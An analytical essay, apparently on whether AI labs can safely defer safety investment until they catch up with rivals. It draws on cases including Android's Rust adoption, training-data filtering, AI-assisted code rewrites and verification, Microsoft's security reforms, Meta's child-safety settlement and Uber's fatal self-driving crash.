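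This worked because flaws were concentrated in new code. Programmers gradually find and fix the flaws in old code, while each batch of unsafe new code adds more. Suppose new code adds 100 hidden flaws a year, and programmers find and fix half of all hidden flaws each year. Discoveries will settle at 100 a year. If all new code then becomes safe, discoveries fall to 50, 25 and about 12 over the next three years, even though nobody has rewritten the old code. If programmers find only a twentieth of the hidden flaws each year, discoveries fall more slowly, to 95, 90 and 86.

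So a late change helps quickly when old flaws don't last long. AI labs should benefit in the same way because they write a lot of new code. But some old flaws last for decades. *AI found 12 of 12 OpenSSL zero-days*, a forum post about a widely used encryption library, describes three flaws that had gone unnoticed for 25 to 27 years. Old code that seemed safe because nobody had found flaws in it may look less safe as AI gets better at finding them.

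Rust also seems to have made Google's programmers faster. Vander Stoep reports that Rust changes spend about 25 percent less time in review than C++ changes, and that Google undoes medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often as C++ changes of that size. This was not a controlled experiment, and teams may have chosen Rust for work that suited it. Still, the example is encouraging for a lab that has caught up, because the safer method did not obviously slow anyone down.

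Vander Stoep estimates that Android's C and C++ code has had about 1,000 memory flaws per million lines, compared with 0.2 for Rust. The Rust figure comes from one flaw in about five million lines, so allowing for chance, the true rate could be as high as about 1.1. That would still be some 900 times lower than the rate for C and C++, although people have had less time to find flaws in the newer Rust code.

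That one Rust flaw never reached a public release. Even if it had, a protection Google had added to Android's memory system would have stopped attackers from exploiting it. Google used such protections and automated bug-finding throughout this period, so Rust may not be the only cause of the decline. Protections added around a system can be useful even when engineers are also making the system itself safer.

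### Safety inside an AI model

Developers train an AI model on an enormous collection of text rather than writing it line by line, so engineers can't replace its dangerous parts one at a time. This initial training gives the model most of its knowledge. Developers then train it further to behave well, for example by refusing to help with weapons, and may add filters that block dangerous questions and answers. A lab can revise these later safeguards without repeating the initial training, but the dangerous knowledge is still in the model.

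In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) filtered text related to biological threats out of the training data and trained fairly small models from scratch on the rest. They focused mainly on open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. The filtered models resisted tampering much better than models with safeguards added after training, and they did about as well on unrelated tasks. However, they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it with a question, so filtering does not replace other safeguards.

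This is probably the clearest technical case where timing matters. A lab that trained on unfiltered data can't get the same protection later by adding a refusal. It has to filter the data and retrain from scratch, which is expensive for a large model. If the lab has already published the weights, releasing a safer successor doesn't change the copies people have downloaded.

But labs train new models often, much as Android's programmers keep writing new code. A lab that reaches parity with an unfiltered model could filter the data for its next one, so only one generation might go unfiltered. Well before that next training run, the lab would have to decide which topics to remove, build a filter and check that it doesn't remove useful medicine along with the dangerous biology. If the filter is a month late, the lab must either delay the run or leave filtering until the next one. A lab under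 pressure from close rivals will be tempted to put off the filtering.

Most leading companies keep their best models on their own servers, where customers can't alter the weights. Safety measures added late are more useful in this setting, because the company can watch how people use the model and update its filters at any time. Data filtering suits some hazards much better than others. Removing knowledge about pathogens is a fairly well-defined task, but there is no comparable set of documents whose removal would prevent a model from deceiving its users or pursuing a goal too aggressively.

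### Cheaper rework

AI has recently made some late changes to software far cheaper. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes moving Bun, a popular tool for running JavaScript programs, from Zig to Rust. Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand, and a long history of crashes and memory leaks. Sumner, Bun's creator, ran about 64 copies of Anthropic's Claude at a time. For each file, one copy wrote the translation and at least two others checked it for mistakes without seeing the first copy's reasoning. The job took 11 days and would have cost about $165,000 at public prices.

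Sumner estimates that rewriting Bun in Rust by hand would have taken three engineers about a year. By that estimate, the AI rewrite cost $55,000 for each year of an engineer's work it saved. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a conventional rewrite estimated at nine months turns into two years or more because colleagues keep adding features to the old version. Sumner says the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the same sorts of bugs forever, rather than to do a slower rewrite.

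The new version fixed 128 bugs and introduced 19 known ones, which the team has since repaired. In one test that repeated the same job 2,000 times, memory use fell from 6,745 to 609 megabytes. Sumner works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, so he has an interest in making Claude look good.

AI has also made it easier to prove things about existing programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries in a project with the company Theorem. Such proofs used to take experts years. According to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a program of 18,000 machine instructions needed about 600,000 lines of proof. Nobody has to read all that, because a small, trusted program checks every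 step. Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction* that it doesn't matter if an AI writes nonsense, since the checker will reject it.

The libraries were finished products that people already used, and Claude found and repaired hundreds of previously unnoticed bugs during the work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that the programs are guaranteed not to crash or misuse memory, but only for 239 particular ways of running the code, on inputs smaller than 64 megabytes and in a simplified model of one kind of computer.

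Both projects relied on tests that already existed. Bun had about 60,000, and they didn't depend on the language Bun was written in, so Claude could check the new version against them. Theorem and Anthropic turned the libraries' tests into precise statements for Claude to prove. A lab that put off testing along with the rest of its safety work would have nothing similar to check against. It could ask an AI to write tests for the finished system, but tests derived from what the system does now might record its flaws as correct behavior.

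### What cheaper rework does to the case for waiting

Falling costs do strengthen the case for deferral somewhat. In the earlier example of option value, with harm of 1 during the wait, waiting was better only if the lab was more than two-thirds likely to keep its promise. If the later program costs 0.2 instead of 1, waiting wins when

3.8q − 1 > 1,

so the lab needs only about a 53 percent chance of following through. But the AI tools that make repairs cheaper also make it easier for attackers to find and exploit flaws in the meantime. If that raises the harm during the wait from 1 to 1.5, the required chance goes back up to about 66 percent.

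A lab also doesn't need to reach parity before it uses these tools. A company that is a year behind can pay to use a rival's best model to look for bugs in its own systems. The falling cost of rework may be a reason to leave a big rewrite until next year, but it is a weak reason to wait until the lab has caught up.

### The work that stays expensive

The savings are largest where a computer can check the result. At an AI lab, such work probably includes moving old code to safer languages, repairing access controls, adding logs and finding many of the flaws that might let someone steal the model weights. A lab that neglected this work could catch up on it much faster in late 2026 than two years earlier.

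Deciding what to check is harder to automate. Tolmach and Klaus (2026) argue in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs become easier to produce, the difficulty moves to correctly describing what the software should do and the conditions it will run in. They write for a company that sells this kind of verification, but independent programmers have similar worries. Keles (2026) is optimistic about the technique in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, but has little confidence in a system just because someone says it has been formally verified, since verified systems can still have bugs.

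Some bugs are harder to recognize than crashes. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) deals with software that breaks unstated rules about how it should work, which rarely causes the failures that automated tools detect. Many hazards of AI models are similar. A model that gives a stranger useful advice on making a weapon is running normally as a program, and nobody has a complete formal definition of harmful advice that a proof could use.

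People also have to act on what the tools find. Anthropic used an AI model called Claude Mythos Preview to search 281 open-source projects and collected 23,019 possible vulnerabilities. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked*, outside security firms had reviewed 1,900 of them by May 22, 2026, and judged about 91 percent to be real. Only 97 fixes had been added to the projects by then. Anthropic blames a shortage of people to check the results. A lab that began its safety work all at once could produce a similar backlog, and its few experienced reviewers would have to decide what to handle first.

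In safety work, these tools help least with deciding whether to release a system. An AI can gather test results and summarize them for a meeting, but someone still has to decide how much remaining risk is acceptable and have the authority to refuse. The Bun rewrite took 11 days, but even it needed this sort of judgment. When Sumner merged the new code on May 14, he was confident enough to commit to the rewrite but not to release it, and the team went on to complete 11 rounds of security review. The developers were still deciding who should get the new version in July, when the programmer Simon Willison (2026) found it already running inside Anthropic's own coding tool, while Bun's latest regular release was still the old one.

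## Microsoft's late turn to security and what became of it

By 2001, Windows ran on most of the world's personal computers, and Microsoft had a poor reputation for security. Over the next few years, the company overhauled the way its engineers wrote software. It is probably the best-documented example of a company that dominated its market before investing seriously in security, though nobody there seems to have planned it that way.

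### The worms and the halt

In July 2001, Microsoft learned of Code Red, a worm (a program that copies itself from one computer to another). It infected more than 300,000 Windows computers in two weeks, according to Microsoft's *Life in the digital crosshairs*. A second worm, Nimda, struck that year. SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Shares Untold Story Behind Security Development Lifecycle* reports that the company had to bus engineers to its support center in the early 2000s to help answer calls about security incidents.

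Microsoft already had some security staff, including Michael Howard. In a collection of memoirs that Microsoft published for the twentieth anniversary of these events, he recalls that his small team advised product groups one at a time. This worked well but could not reach the whole company. After the worms, some customers began to reconsider using IIS, Microsoft's web server. That autumn, the developers of .NET, a new platform for building programs and online services, stopped work to take security training and hunt for flaws. In December, Howard spent two hours explaining security flaws to Bill Gates, Microsoft's co-founder and chairman.

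On January 15, 2002, Gates wrote to every employee that when they had to choose between adding a feature and fixing a security problem, "we need to choose security". His reasons were partly commercial, since he thought people would otherwise be unwilling or unable to use Microsoft's new products. When Gates praised a change to the Outlook email program that stopped viruses from spreading, The Register replied that it had taken "years of grinding public humiliation" to get that simple change made.

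In February the Windows division stopped writing new code. Glenn Pittaway, a security director at Microsoft, told SecurityWeek that people first thought this "a ridiculous idea", because .NET had a few hundred developers and Windows had about 9,000 people. More than 8,500 engineers took part. InternetNews' *Microsoft Spent $100M on Trustworthy Computing* reports that Gates later told customers that managers had expected the halt to last 30 days. It lasted nearly twice as long and cost over $100 million.

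That comes to roughly 1,400 years of engineers' work at about $70,000 a year, which is close to a salary, so the figure probably leaves out any sales that Microsoft lost through delay. eWeek's *Microsoft Puts Meat Behind Security Push* reports that the company postponed the release of its next server software, later called Windows Server 2003, and a test version of its SQL Server database because the review was still going on.

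### How the Security Development Lifecycle worked

Engineers can find the flaws in existing code during a halt, but they will add new ones when they go back to writing new code. Microsoft's longer-term answer, formally launched in July 2004, was the Security Development Lifecycle (SDL), a set of required steps from planning a product to supporting it after release. *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle* (Lipner and Howard, 2005) describes the steps.

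At the start of a project, the product team asked a central security team for an adviser, whom Microsoft called a "security buddy". The adviser reviewed the plans and told the product team what it would have to do before release, so that it would not first learn of the requirements a month before launch.

During design, the team carried out threat modeling. For each component, it listed what an attacker might want, how they could reach it, what harm could follow and how likely that was, then chose a defense for each threat. A team building a web server, for instance, might list the private files on the machine and consider what a malicious request from the internet could do to them. Microsoft's security staff considered threat modeling the most valuable part of the process because everybody else used it to decide where to look. The team also had to switch off features that few customers needed,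 so that a flaw in one of them would expose fewer people.

While writing code, programmers ran tools that scanned it for common mistakes, and others that fed a program malformed data to see if it would break. People then reviewed the code by hand, since the tools missed things. When the product was nearly complete, the whole team repeated the 2002 halt on a smaller scale, reviewing old code as well as new. Lipner and Howard admit that the timing of this step was accidental at first, because Windows Server 2003 happened to be nearly complete when Gates sent his memo. The company later decided that this was a good time for such a review anyway.

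Engineers had to take security training every year, because most had learned little at university about writing secure software. A typical course took half a day.

Finally, two to six months before the product was finished, the central team reviewed it. The reviewers, who did not work for the product group, interviewed its staff, tried to break into major products and checked bugs that the group had dismissed as harmless. If they found a pattern of flaws, the group was supposed to return to the earlier step that had failed, rather than just fix those flaws. Besides passing or failing the product, the review was also meant to show top management how well the software would stand up to attack. The review was mandatory, but Lipner and Howard do not say that the security team had an absolute veto.

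The central team was small compared with the engineering staff, and it left product groups responsible for fixing their own software. The process was mandatory for software that handled personal data, was supplied to organizations or connected to a network. Howard said this requirement covered about 90 percent of products (Naraine, 2005, *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*). Games for very young children were exempt.

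### Whether the software got safer

Lipner and Howard compared the security bulletins, or public notices of fixes, that Microsoft issued for products before and after the change.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Bulletins for Windows server software | 62 (Windows 2000) | 24 (Windows Server 2003) |
| All Microsoft bulletins in a year | 72 (2002) | 45 (2004) |
| Exploitable flaws found in tests of Office | 126 (Office 2003) | 7 (Office 2010) |

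Naraine reports the figures in the first two rows. Lipner and Howard report significant improvements in SQL Server and the email server Exchange after updates that followed a security review. They compared the 24 months before and after the update for SQL Server, and the 18 months before and after for Exchange. IIS, the web server that customers had been reconsidering in 2001, needed only one bulletin in the two years after Windows Server 2003 was released, for a component that was switched off by default.

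They warned that it was "premature" to make conclusive claims, because the numbers were small and the periods short, yet they still concluded that the process was effective. Their caution seems more justified than their conclusion. The comparisons for SQL Server and Exchange each follow one product over time, and as the Android example showed, the flaws left in old code dwindle as people find them, even if nothing else changes. The Windows comparison is fairer because it covers two products soon after their releases. However, Microsoft had to re-grade the older bulletins because its rating system had since changed. Microsoft's *An Update on the Windows Server 2003 Vulnerability Count* (2004) responds to critics of an earlier version of this comparison by explaining that staff had applied the same rules to both products.

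Outside measures are harder to find. The last row of the table comes from Dan Kaminsky, an independent security researcher, who fed malformed files to several versions of Office. His test is better evidence than a count of bulletins because the result doesn't depend on how many people were looking for flaws in each version. However, the result comes to us through Microsoft's *A Decade of SDL*, where it is quoted by Steve Lipner, who ran the SDL. Office 2003 came out after Microsoft had already trained the Office developers and reviewed their code, so if the test is sound, most of the improvement came from the years of routine security work that followed.

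Analysts whom Computerworld interviewed agreed that Windows Vista had fewer flaws in its first year than Windows XP had in its own, but they doubted the value of such counts. One preferred to ask what attackers were targeting and how much trouble customers had installing fixes. ESJ's *Security Vulnerabilities Down but Still Strong* (2011) reports that disclosures of flaws were also falling across the industry by late 2010, so Microsoft's process can't explain all of the later decline. James Forshaw, an outside researcher who has spent most of his career attacking Windows, wrote for the anniversary that exploitable bugs were definitely harder to find than twenty years earlier, but that there were more places to look for them.

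Taken together, this is decent evidence that Microsoft's newer software became harder to attack, but much weaker evidence of how much harder.

### The group loses its separate home

A central group, Trustworthy Computing, had led this work since 2002. In September 2014 Microsoft moved the group into its Cloud and Enterprise division and sent its privacy specialists to engineering and legal departments. Critics saw this as a retreat. The group's head, Scott Charney, denied it in Microsoft's *Looking Forward* (2014), writing that he had designed the changes himself and that they were "not about the company's loss of focus". His team would still run the SDL for the whole company.

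Charney had a serious argument for moving security staff closer to the engineers who worked on online services. The process had developed for boxed software that shipped every three years, and Microsoft was now running services that its engineers changed constantly. But the security group lost some independence, because it now sat inside one of the divisions whose products it had to judge.

The dates make it hard to blame the reorganization for what went wrong later. In 2009, hackers attacked Google and more than two dozen other companies in a campaign known as Operation Aurora, targeting the systems that confirm who a user is. Microsoft's main cloud rivals redesigned their systems in response, but Microsoft did not do enough to rebuild its own, even though Trustworthy Computing was still a separate group for the first five years after the attacks.

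### The 2023 intrusion

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to the Chinese government read the email of more than 500 people and 22 organizations that used Microsoft's Exchange Online service. The victims included the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The hackers downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how they did it. The board was a panel of officials and private experts that investigated major cyber incidents for the US government.

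The hackers had a signing key, a secret number that Microsoft's systems use to certify that a user has logged in. Anyone with such a key can forge these certificates, so companies replace their keys regularly to ensure that a stolen one soon becomes useless. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. Staff replaced consumer keys by hand, and after this process led to a major outage in 2021, they stopped replacing them at all. Microsoft had automated key replacement for its business customers but never finished doing so for consumers, and it had no alarm for keys that were too old. A separate programming error then let the hackers use the consumer key to open business and government accounts.

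State Department staff discovered the intrusion using detailed logs that their department had paid extra for. Microsoft investigated 46 theories of how the hackers got the key and had not confirmed any of them by the time the board finished its review. In September 2023 the company published a probable explanation. It soon realized that it had no evidence for this explanation, but did not correct it until March 2024.

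The board concluded that the intrusion "was preventable and should never have occurred". It described a corporate culture that neglected security investment and careful risk management, quoted Gates's memo and found that Microsoft had "drifted away from this ethos". The comparison with rivals is the most damaging part, because every protection that the board recommended was already in use at one or more major cloud companies. Google had automated key replacement where it could and kept a record of the login certificates it issued, so that it could spot a forgery. Amazon and Oracle had other designs that limited what a thief could do.

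The decision about the keys shows how drift can happen. Gates had ordered staff to choose security over other priorities, but in this case keeping the service running came first. The staff involved may not have seen it that way. They reasonably paused a risky procedure after an accident, and nobody treated replacing it as urgent.

Most of these failures were also outside the SDL's original purpose, which was to stop programmers from releasing flawed code. The error that let a consumer key open business accounts was a coding flaw, but replacing keys, keeping logs and checking the laptops of newly acquired companies are part of running a service. In the same anniversary collection, published the year before the intrusion, Microsoft's engineers described at length how they had adapted the SDL to the cloud. They had probably done a great deal, but their work did not extend to an old login system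 for consumers.

### The second turn

Microsoft announced the Secure Future Initiative in November 2023, while the board was still investigating. Two months later it disclosed that another group of hackers, which the US government has linked to Russian intelligence, had broken into its corporate email. After the board's report, Microsoft expanded the initiative. It promised in *Security above all else* (2024) to base part of top executives' pay on progress against security plans and milestones. In a message to staff quoted by Unmitigated Risk, the chief executive, Satya Nadella, wrote that if they faced a tradeoff between security and another priority, they should "Do security." The company also appointed 13 deputy security chiefs to oversee engineering divisions and central security functions.

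By April 2025, Microsoft had put the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months into the effort, according to its report *Securing our future* (2025). That is about 31,000 years of work, some 22 times as much as the Windows halt. But Microsoft kept developing its main products this time, although the board had suggested that Microsoft's leaders consider putting security ahead of new features for a while. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* disputes the company's claim to the largest security effort in history because this development continued, and notes that Microsoft was rushing to add AI to everything at the same time.

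The latest results are from July 2026. Login methods that resist phishing (tricking people into giving up their passwords) now protect 99.97 percent of user and device combinations at Microsoft. The company has removed 1.4 million unused applications and cut off public access to more than 732,000 resources, and over 99 percent of full-time employees have completed the required training, according to Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2026). Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists only three of the initiative's objectives as having reached their target, with three close and twelve having made significant progress.

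Microsoft chose these measures and assessed its own performance on them, and most of them count precautions rather than break-ins. Removing unused applications closes off routes that attackers have used before, so the figures are useful, but they don't show whether someone has stopped doing another dull but essential task. The board recommended that a US government agency check the major cloud companies' practices every year and publish the results, which would be more convincing evidence.

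The initiative has already changed leaders. TechRepublic's *Microsoft Overhauls Security Leadership as AI Expands Enterprise Attack Surface* reports that Charlie Bell, the security chief who had run it, moved to a job overseeing engineering quality, and that Hayete Gallot took over security. It is too early to say what difference that will make.

### Microsoft and the four tests

Microsoft did well after 2002 on the first test, whether the investment arrived. It had made no earlier promise to invest, but it paid for the halt, the training, the tools and a growing central team. In cloud login systems, where it can be compared with rivals, it fell short.

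It clearly passed the second, because managers delayed important products and the first final review significantly changed which features were on by default in Windows Server 2003.

The result on the third test is mixed. Microsoft still describes the SDL as mandatory for all its software, more than two decades and two changes of chief executive after Gates. But Gates had also asked for security to come first whenever it conflicted with something else, and by 2021 that was no longer happening in at least one critical area. A company can evidently keep an embedded practice in one part of its work while another part decays, so "about a decade" is only a rough estimate of how long the priority lasted.

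Nobody can fully measure the harm from Microsoft's delay. Its newer products had fewer flaws, but customers kept using the older ones. Gates said in 2002 that email viruses were still spreading through computers whose owners had not installed the updates. The harm also includes the damage from the worms of 2001, which exploited software that Microsoft had sold while security was a low priority.

### Why it lasted as long as it did

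The final review was probably the most important feature. Every product group wants to release its product, and Microsoft tied the security work to the release, so even engineers who found the process tedious had to go through it. The reviewers also worked outside the product group, so they had less to lose from a delay.

Earlier security work also helped Microsoft. Howard's team had spent months learning which mistakes programmers made, he had just co-written a book about them, and the .NET developers had tried a halt on a small scale. An AI lab that had put off safety more completely would have nobody to write the training course. When the halt came, thousands of people changed what they were doing at once. Brandts and Cooper's stuck groups also tended to do better when several members raised their effort together.

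Gates's role makes the case harder to generalize. If companies do keep habits from their founding, Gates, as Microsoft's co-founder, was unusually well placed to tell employees to drop them. A hired chief executive or a head of safety might not get the same response.

Another likely reason is that outsiders could count the failures. Microsoft published its security bulletins, journalists counted them, and worms were impossible to hide, but customers couldn't see whether Microsoft was replacing its signing keys. This fits Meyer and Rowan's argument that real work can most easily differ from formal policy where outsiders can't judge the result. If the same is true of AI labs, late safety investment should hold up best against harmful outputs that users can post online, and worst in areas outsiders can't see, such as internal monitoring.

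### What dominance paid for

Microsoft's revenue in the year to June 2002 was about $28 billion, so the halt cost roughly a third of one percent of it. As far as anyone can tell, the delay cost little more, because most Windows customers had no easy alternative. Few could move a whole company to another operating system over a late product.

A lab that has only just caught up with its rivals is in a different position from Microsoft in 2002, because its customers can often switch to a rival's model in an afternoon. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a team with a big lead can be careful and still win, and Microsoft's position was closer to that team's. Microsoft's success is therefore evidence that a dominant company can reform late, but weaker evidence that a lab that has just caught up can.

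Microsoft had dominated personal computing for years before the worms without acting on security, and it began its second effort only after a humiliating intrusion. Both times, it acted when customers or the government had lost patience. A lab that plans to invest in security once it catches up is counting on parity to prompt a change that took a public failure at Microsoft.

In the cloud business, Microsoft didn't have its old advantage. It was chasing Amazon, and its security fell behind, as someone worried about races would predict. But Google was even further behind Amazon, and it thoroughly rebuilt its login systems after hackers broke into its network in 2009. Competition may have made both companies more tempted to neglect security, but only Microsoft did so.

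## Facebook, Uber, BP and the US nuclear industry

Microsoft is only one company, and it reformed from an unusually strong position. Facebook, Uber, BP and the operators of American nuclear power plants also adopted important safety practices late, after years of running products or plants that could hurt people. None of them called this deferral, and only Uber was chasing a technical leader at the time. But inquiries, lawsuits and company records let us ask the same questions about all four.

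| | What it neglected | What forced the change | Who enforced it | What people measured | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | Harm from posts and from the design of its apps | Foreign interference in an election, then leaks and lawsuits | Mostly Facebook itself, until the courts stepped in | Staff, spending and harmful posts | About seven years for some rules on posts |
| Uber's self-driving unit | Managing the risks of road tests | A pedestrian's death | Mostly Uber, while federal investigators watched | Drivers' attention and the software's performance | At least until Uber sold the unit, two years later |
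| BP | Preventing fires and explosions | An explosion that killed 15 people | A federal regulator and an independent monitor | Injuries, and later the condition of equipment | Repairs were still unfinished after four years |
| Nuclear operators | Training, and learning from each other's mistakes | A partial meltdown | An industry institute, an insurer and a federal regulator | Unplanned shutdowns and private grades | More than 45 years |

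### Facebook hires 30,000 people

Facebook's social network grew for over a decade before the company spent heavily on safety. Until 2014 its motto for engineers was "Move fast and break things". In a 2016 memo that BuzzFeed News later published, a senior executive, Andrew Bosworth, wrote that connecting people was good even if someone died in a terrorist attack planned with Facebook's tools. Bosworth later said he had wanted to start an argument. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, said he strongly disagreed with the memo.

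Facebook changed course after the 2016 US presidential election. Russian operatives had used fake accounts to post about American politics, and the company estimated that up to 126 million people might have seen the posts. In November 2017, Zuckerberg warned investors that spending on security would significantly affect profits. Facebook then had about 10,000 people working on safety and security, and promised to have 20,000 by the end of 2018.

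Facebook made something close to a catch-up commitment and kept it. By September 2021 the company said it had 40,000 people working on safety, many of them contractors who reviewed posts, and had spent more than $13 billion on it since 2016. Its revenue over the same period was more than $300 billion, so it spent roughly 4 percent of revenue on safety. Operating profit fell from 50 percent of revenue in 2017 to 45 percent in 2018, which was still a higher margin than most companies earn. Facebook's experience supports the argument that a rich company can afford safety more easily than a struggling one.

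The money had less effect on decisions about the product. In September 2021 The Wall Street Journal began publishing internal documents from Frances Haugen, a former product manager. One slide about Instagram, which Facebook owns, read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Facebook replied that the figure covered only girls who already had such worries, and that in its research Instagram had helped teenagers with most of the problems they were asked about. In other documents, Facebook's researchers warned that a 2018 change to the ranking of posts rewarded angry ones. The Journal reported that Zuckerberg resisted some of their proposed fixes because people might interact less.

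Facebook paid for good research into its own harms and gave the researchers staff and data, but they had no authority to change how posts were ranked, so the company could ignore their findings. When a company hires safety staff after its product is already making a lot of money, many of their recommendations will threaten that income.

In December 2020, Facebook also broke up the team Haugen had worked on, which dealt with threats to elections. The election the team had been preparing for had taken place a month earlier. The company said it was spreading the team's staff across other groups so their work would reach further. Microsoft gave a similar reason for moving its central security group in 2014.

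The staff were also spread unevenly around the world. According to one leaked document, 87 percent of the time budgeted for classifying misinformation went to the United States, which had about a tenth of the daily users. Facebook called the figure incomplete. Some of the worst harm had already happened outside the United States. In 2017, Myanmar's army drove more than 700,000 Rohingya Muslims out of the country, after years in which people had used Facebook to spread hatred against them. The company accepted in 2018 that it hadn't done enough to stop people from inciting violence there. Later hiring couldn't undo that harm, so any assessment of waiting should include it.

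### Looser rules, then a settlement

In January 2025, Meta, formerly Facebook, ended its fact-checking program in the United States and replaced it with notes written by users. It also dropped some restrictions on posts about immigration and gender. It limited its automated filters mainly to illegal material and serious harms such as terrorism, child exploitation and fraud, and would rely on users to report lesser violations. Zuckerberg said this meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but also that the company would take down fewer innocent people's posts.

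He had some evidence for the second half of that. Meta estimated that one or two in ten of its removals might have been mistakes, and later reported that mistaken removals in the United States had roughly halved by early 2025. Over the same months, the share of views going to violent or graphic posts rose from about 0.07 to 0.09 percent. Someone who thought the old rules were too strict could reasonably call the change a correction. But Meta made it two months after an election that Zuckerberg called a cultural tipping point, and had built up the old system after an earlier election. Its practices seem to have followed political pressure in both directions, which is poor evidence that they were embedded.

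Child safety took a different course because Meta's opponents went to court. Dozens of states sued in 2023, after an investigation that followed the 2021 newspaper reports (Ortutay, 2026, *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial*). They accused Meta of designing features to addict children and hiding the harm. New Mexico brought its own case and won first. In March 2026, a jury there found thousands of violations, which carried a penalty of $375 million (ABC News, 2026, *A look at major lawsuits against Meta and other social media companies*). In August, a judge added $567 million and limited users under 18 to 90 hours a month, or about three hours a day.

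The other states' case went to trial in Oakland on August 18, 2026. Meta settled eight days later, before Zuckerberg could testify, and Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms* reports that the judge approved the agreement the same day. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) states that Meta will pay up to $17 billion over ten years. By default, users under 18 will be limited to two hours a day and have no access between midnight and 6 a.m., unless a parent lifts the limits. Meta must respond to 90 percent of teenagers' reports of harmful content within six hours. An independent auditor will have broad access to the company's information and can report concerns directly to the states.

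The auditor makes this promise much stronger than the one in 2017, when Facebook counted its own staff. Short and Toffel's research on polluters suggests that companies often lose interest in promises made under threat once the threat passes. Here the court order and the auditor keep some of the threat in place for years.

Under one clause, if other social media companies accept similar terms, Meta's daily limit falls to one hour and the night-time block grows to nine hours. This lets Meta accept stricter rules without losing its teenage users to a competitor, which makes the clause especially relevant to labs that fear losing ground to careless rivals. In Gan's model of AI labs, a shared rule like this reduced risk far more than one lab slowing down alone, though rivals may not agree to one.

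Even at the maximum, the payments average $1.7 billion a year, less than 1 percent of Meta's 2025 revenue of $201 billion. *Are the Meta Settlement Terms a Win for Kids* (Jackson, 2026) reports that the whole sum is about three months' profit and that Meta admitted no wrongdoing. Holly Grosshans of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Jackson that settling was a "business decision" that kept damaging evidence from coming out. Others pointed out that teenagers have to turn on the feed that isn't tailored to them, and few people change their settings. Checking everyone's age may also require Meta to collect more data about all its users. According to the Daily Journal's *Meta reaches $17B settlement over youth mental health harms*, the judge worried about ways around the parental controls and about teenagers whose parents can't or won't use them. It is too soon to know how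 well any of these measures work.

### A death in Tempe

Uber's self-driving unit was much more like a lab trying to catch up. Uber set it up in 2015 to compete with Google's project, now called Waymo, and by 2018 it was still far behind. Waymo's test cars in California averaged about 5,600 miles between human interventions in 2017. Uber's cars in Arizona were struggling to reach a target of 13 miles, The New York Times reported. The two companies counted interventions differently and drove on different roads, but those differences can't explain most of the gap.

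On the night of March 18, 2018, one of Uber's cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, worked out what the car's software did in the last seconds. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out the sequence:

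- **5.6 seconds before impact**, the sensors detected her. The software never recognized her as a pedestrian and kept changing its classification between a vehicle, a bicycle and something else. With each change it ignored where she had been before, so it couldn't predict her path. It also had no way to expect a pedestrian to cross outside a crosswalk.
- **1.2 seconds before impact**, the software concluded that a collision was imminent. Engineers had designed it to wait one second before braking hard, in case of a false alarm and to give the human operator time to take over.
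- **0.2 seconds before impact**, the wait ended. By then the car couldn't stop in time, and the software was not designed to apply its maximum braking merely to soften a crash.

The operator was looking down at her phone, which was streaming a television show. She looked up about a second before the car hit Herzberg and began to steer 0.02 seconds before impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

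Uber had removed several protections that might have helped. It had switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking because the braking system's radar might interfere with the test equipment. In the autumn of 2017, it cut the crew of each test car from two people to one so that it could run more cars. A new tablet supposedly made the work simple enough for one person. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, they had caught 18 operators breaking the rule against phones in less than a year.

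Each of these decisions had a sensible reason, but nobody was responsible for assessing their combined effect. The unit employed over 1,000 people but had no safety division, written safety plan or dedicated safety manager. Its head of operations handled safety management without any background in it. Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, which could easily have been mistaken for evidence that the arrangements were good enough.

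The case also undermines the argument that a company far behind its rivals adds little danger. A self-driving car that is less capable than its rivals is more dangerous. The argument works for misuse, where the harm comes from what a model can do, but fails for accidents, which happen when a product is unreliable. AI agents that act on their own in real computer systems can cause both kinds of harm.

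### Uber's reforms and the sale

Uber stopped testing on public roads the next day, and Arizona's governor suspended its permission to test a week later. The company closed its Arizona program in May and laid off almost 300 workers there, according to Transport Topics' *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*. Uber's cars began driving themselves on public roads again in December 2018, limited to a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh and a top speed of 25 miles an hour.

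Some fixes were quick, and within six months of the crash Uber had corrected the flaws that mattered most in it. Its engineers changed the frequency of the radar they had added so that Volvo's emergency braking could work alongside their own system. They also changed the software to allow for people crossing anywhere and to keep track of where an object had been. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the September 2018 software recognized the pedestrian from 88 meters away and braked more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

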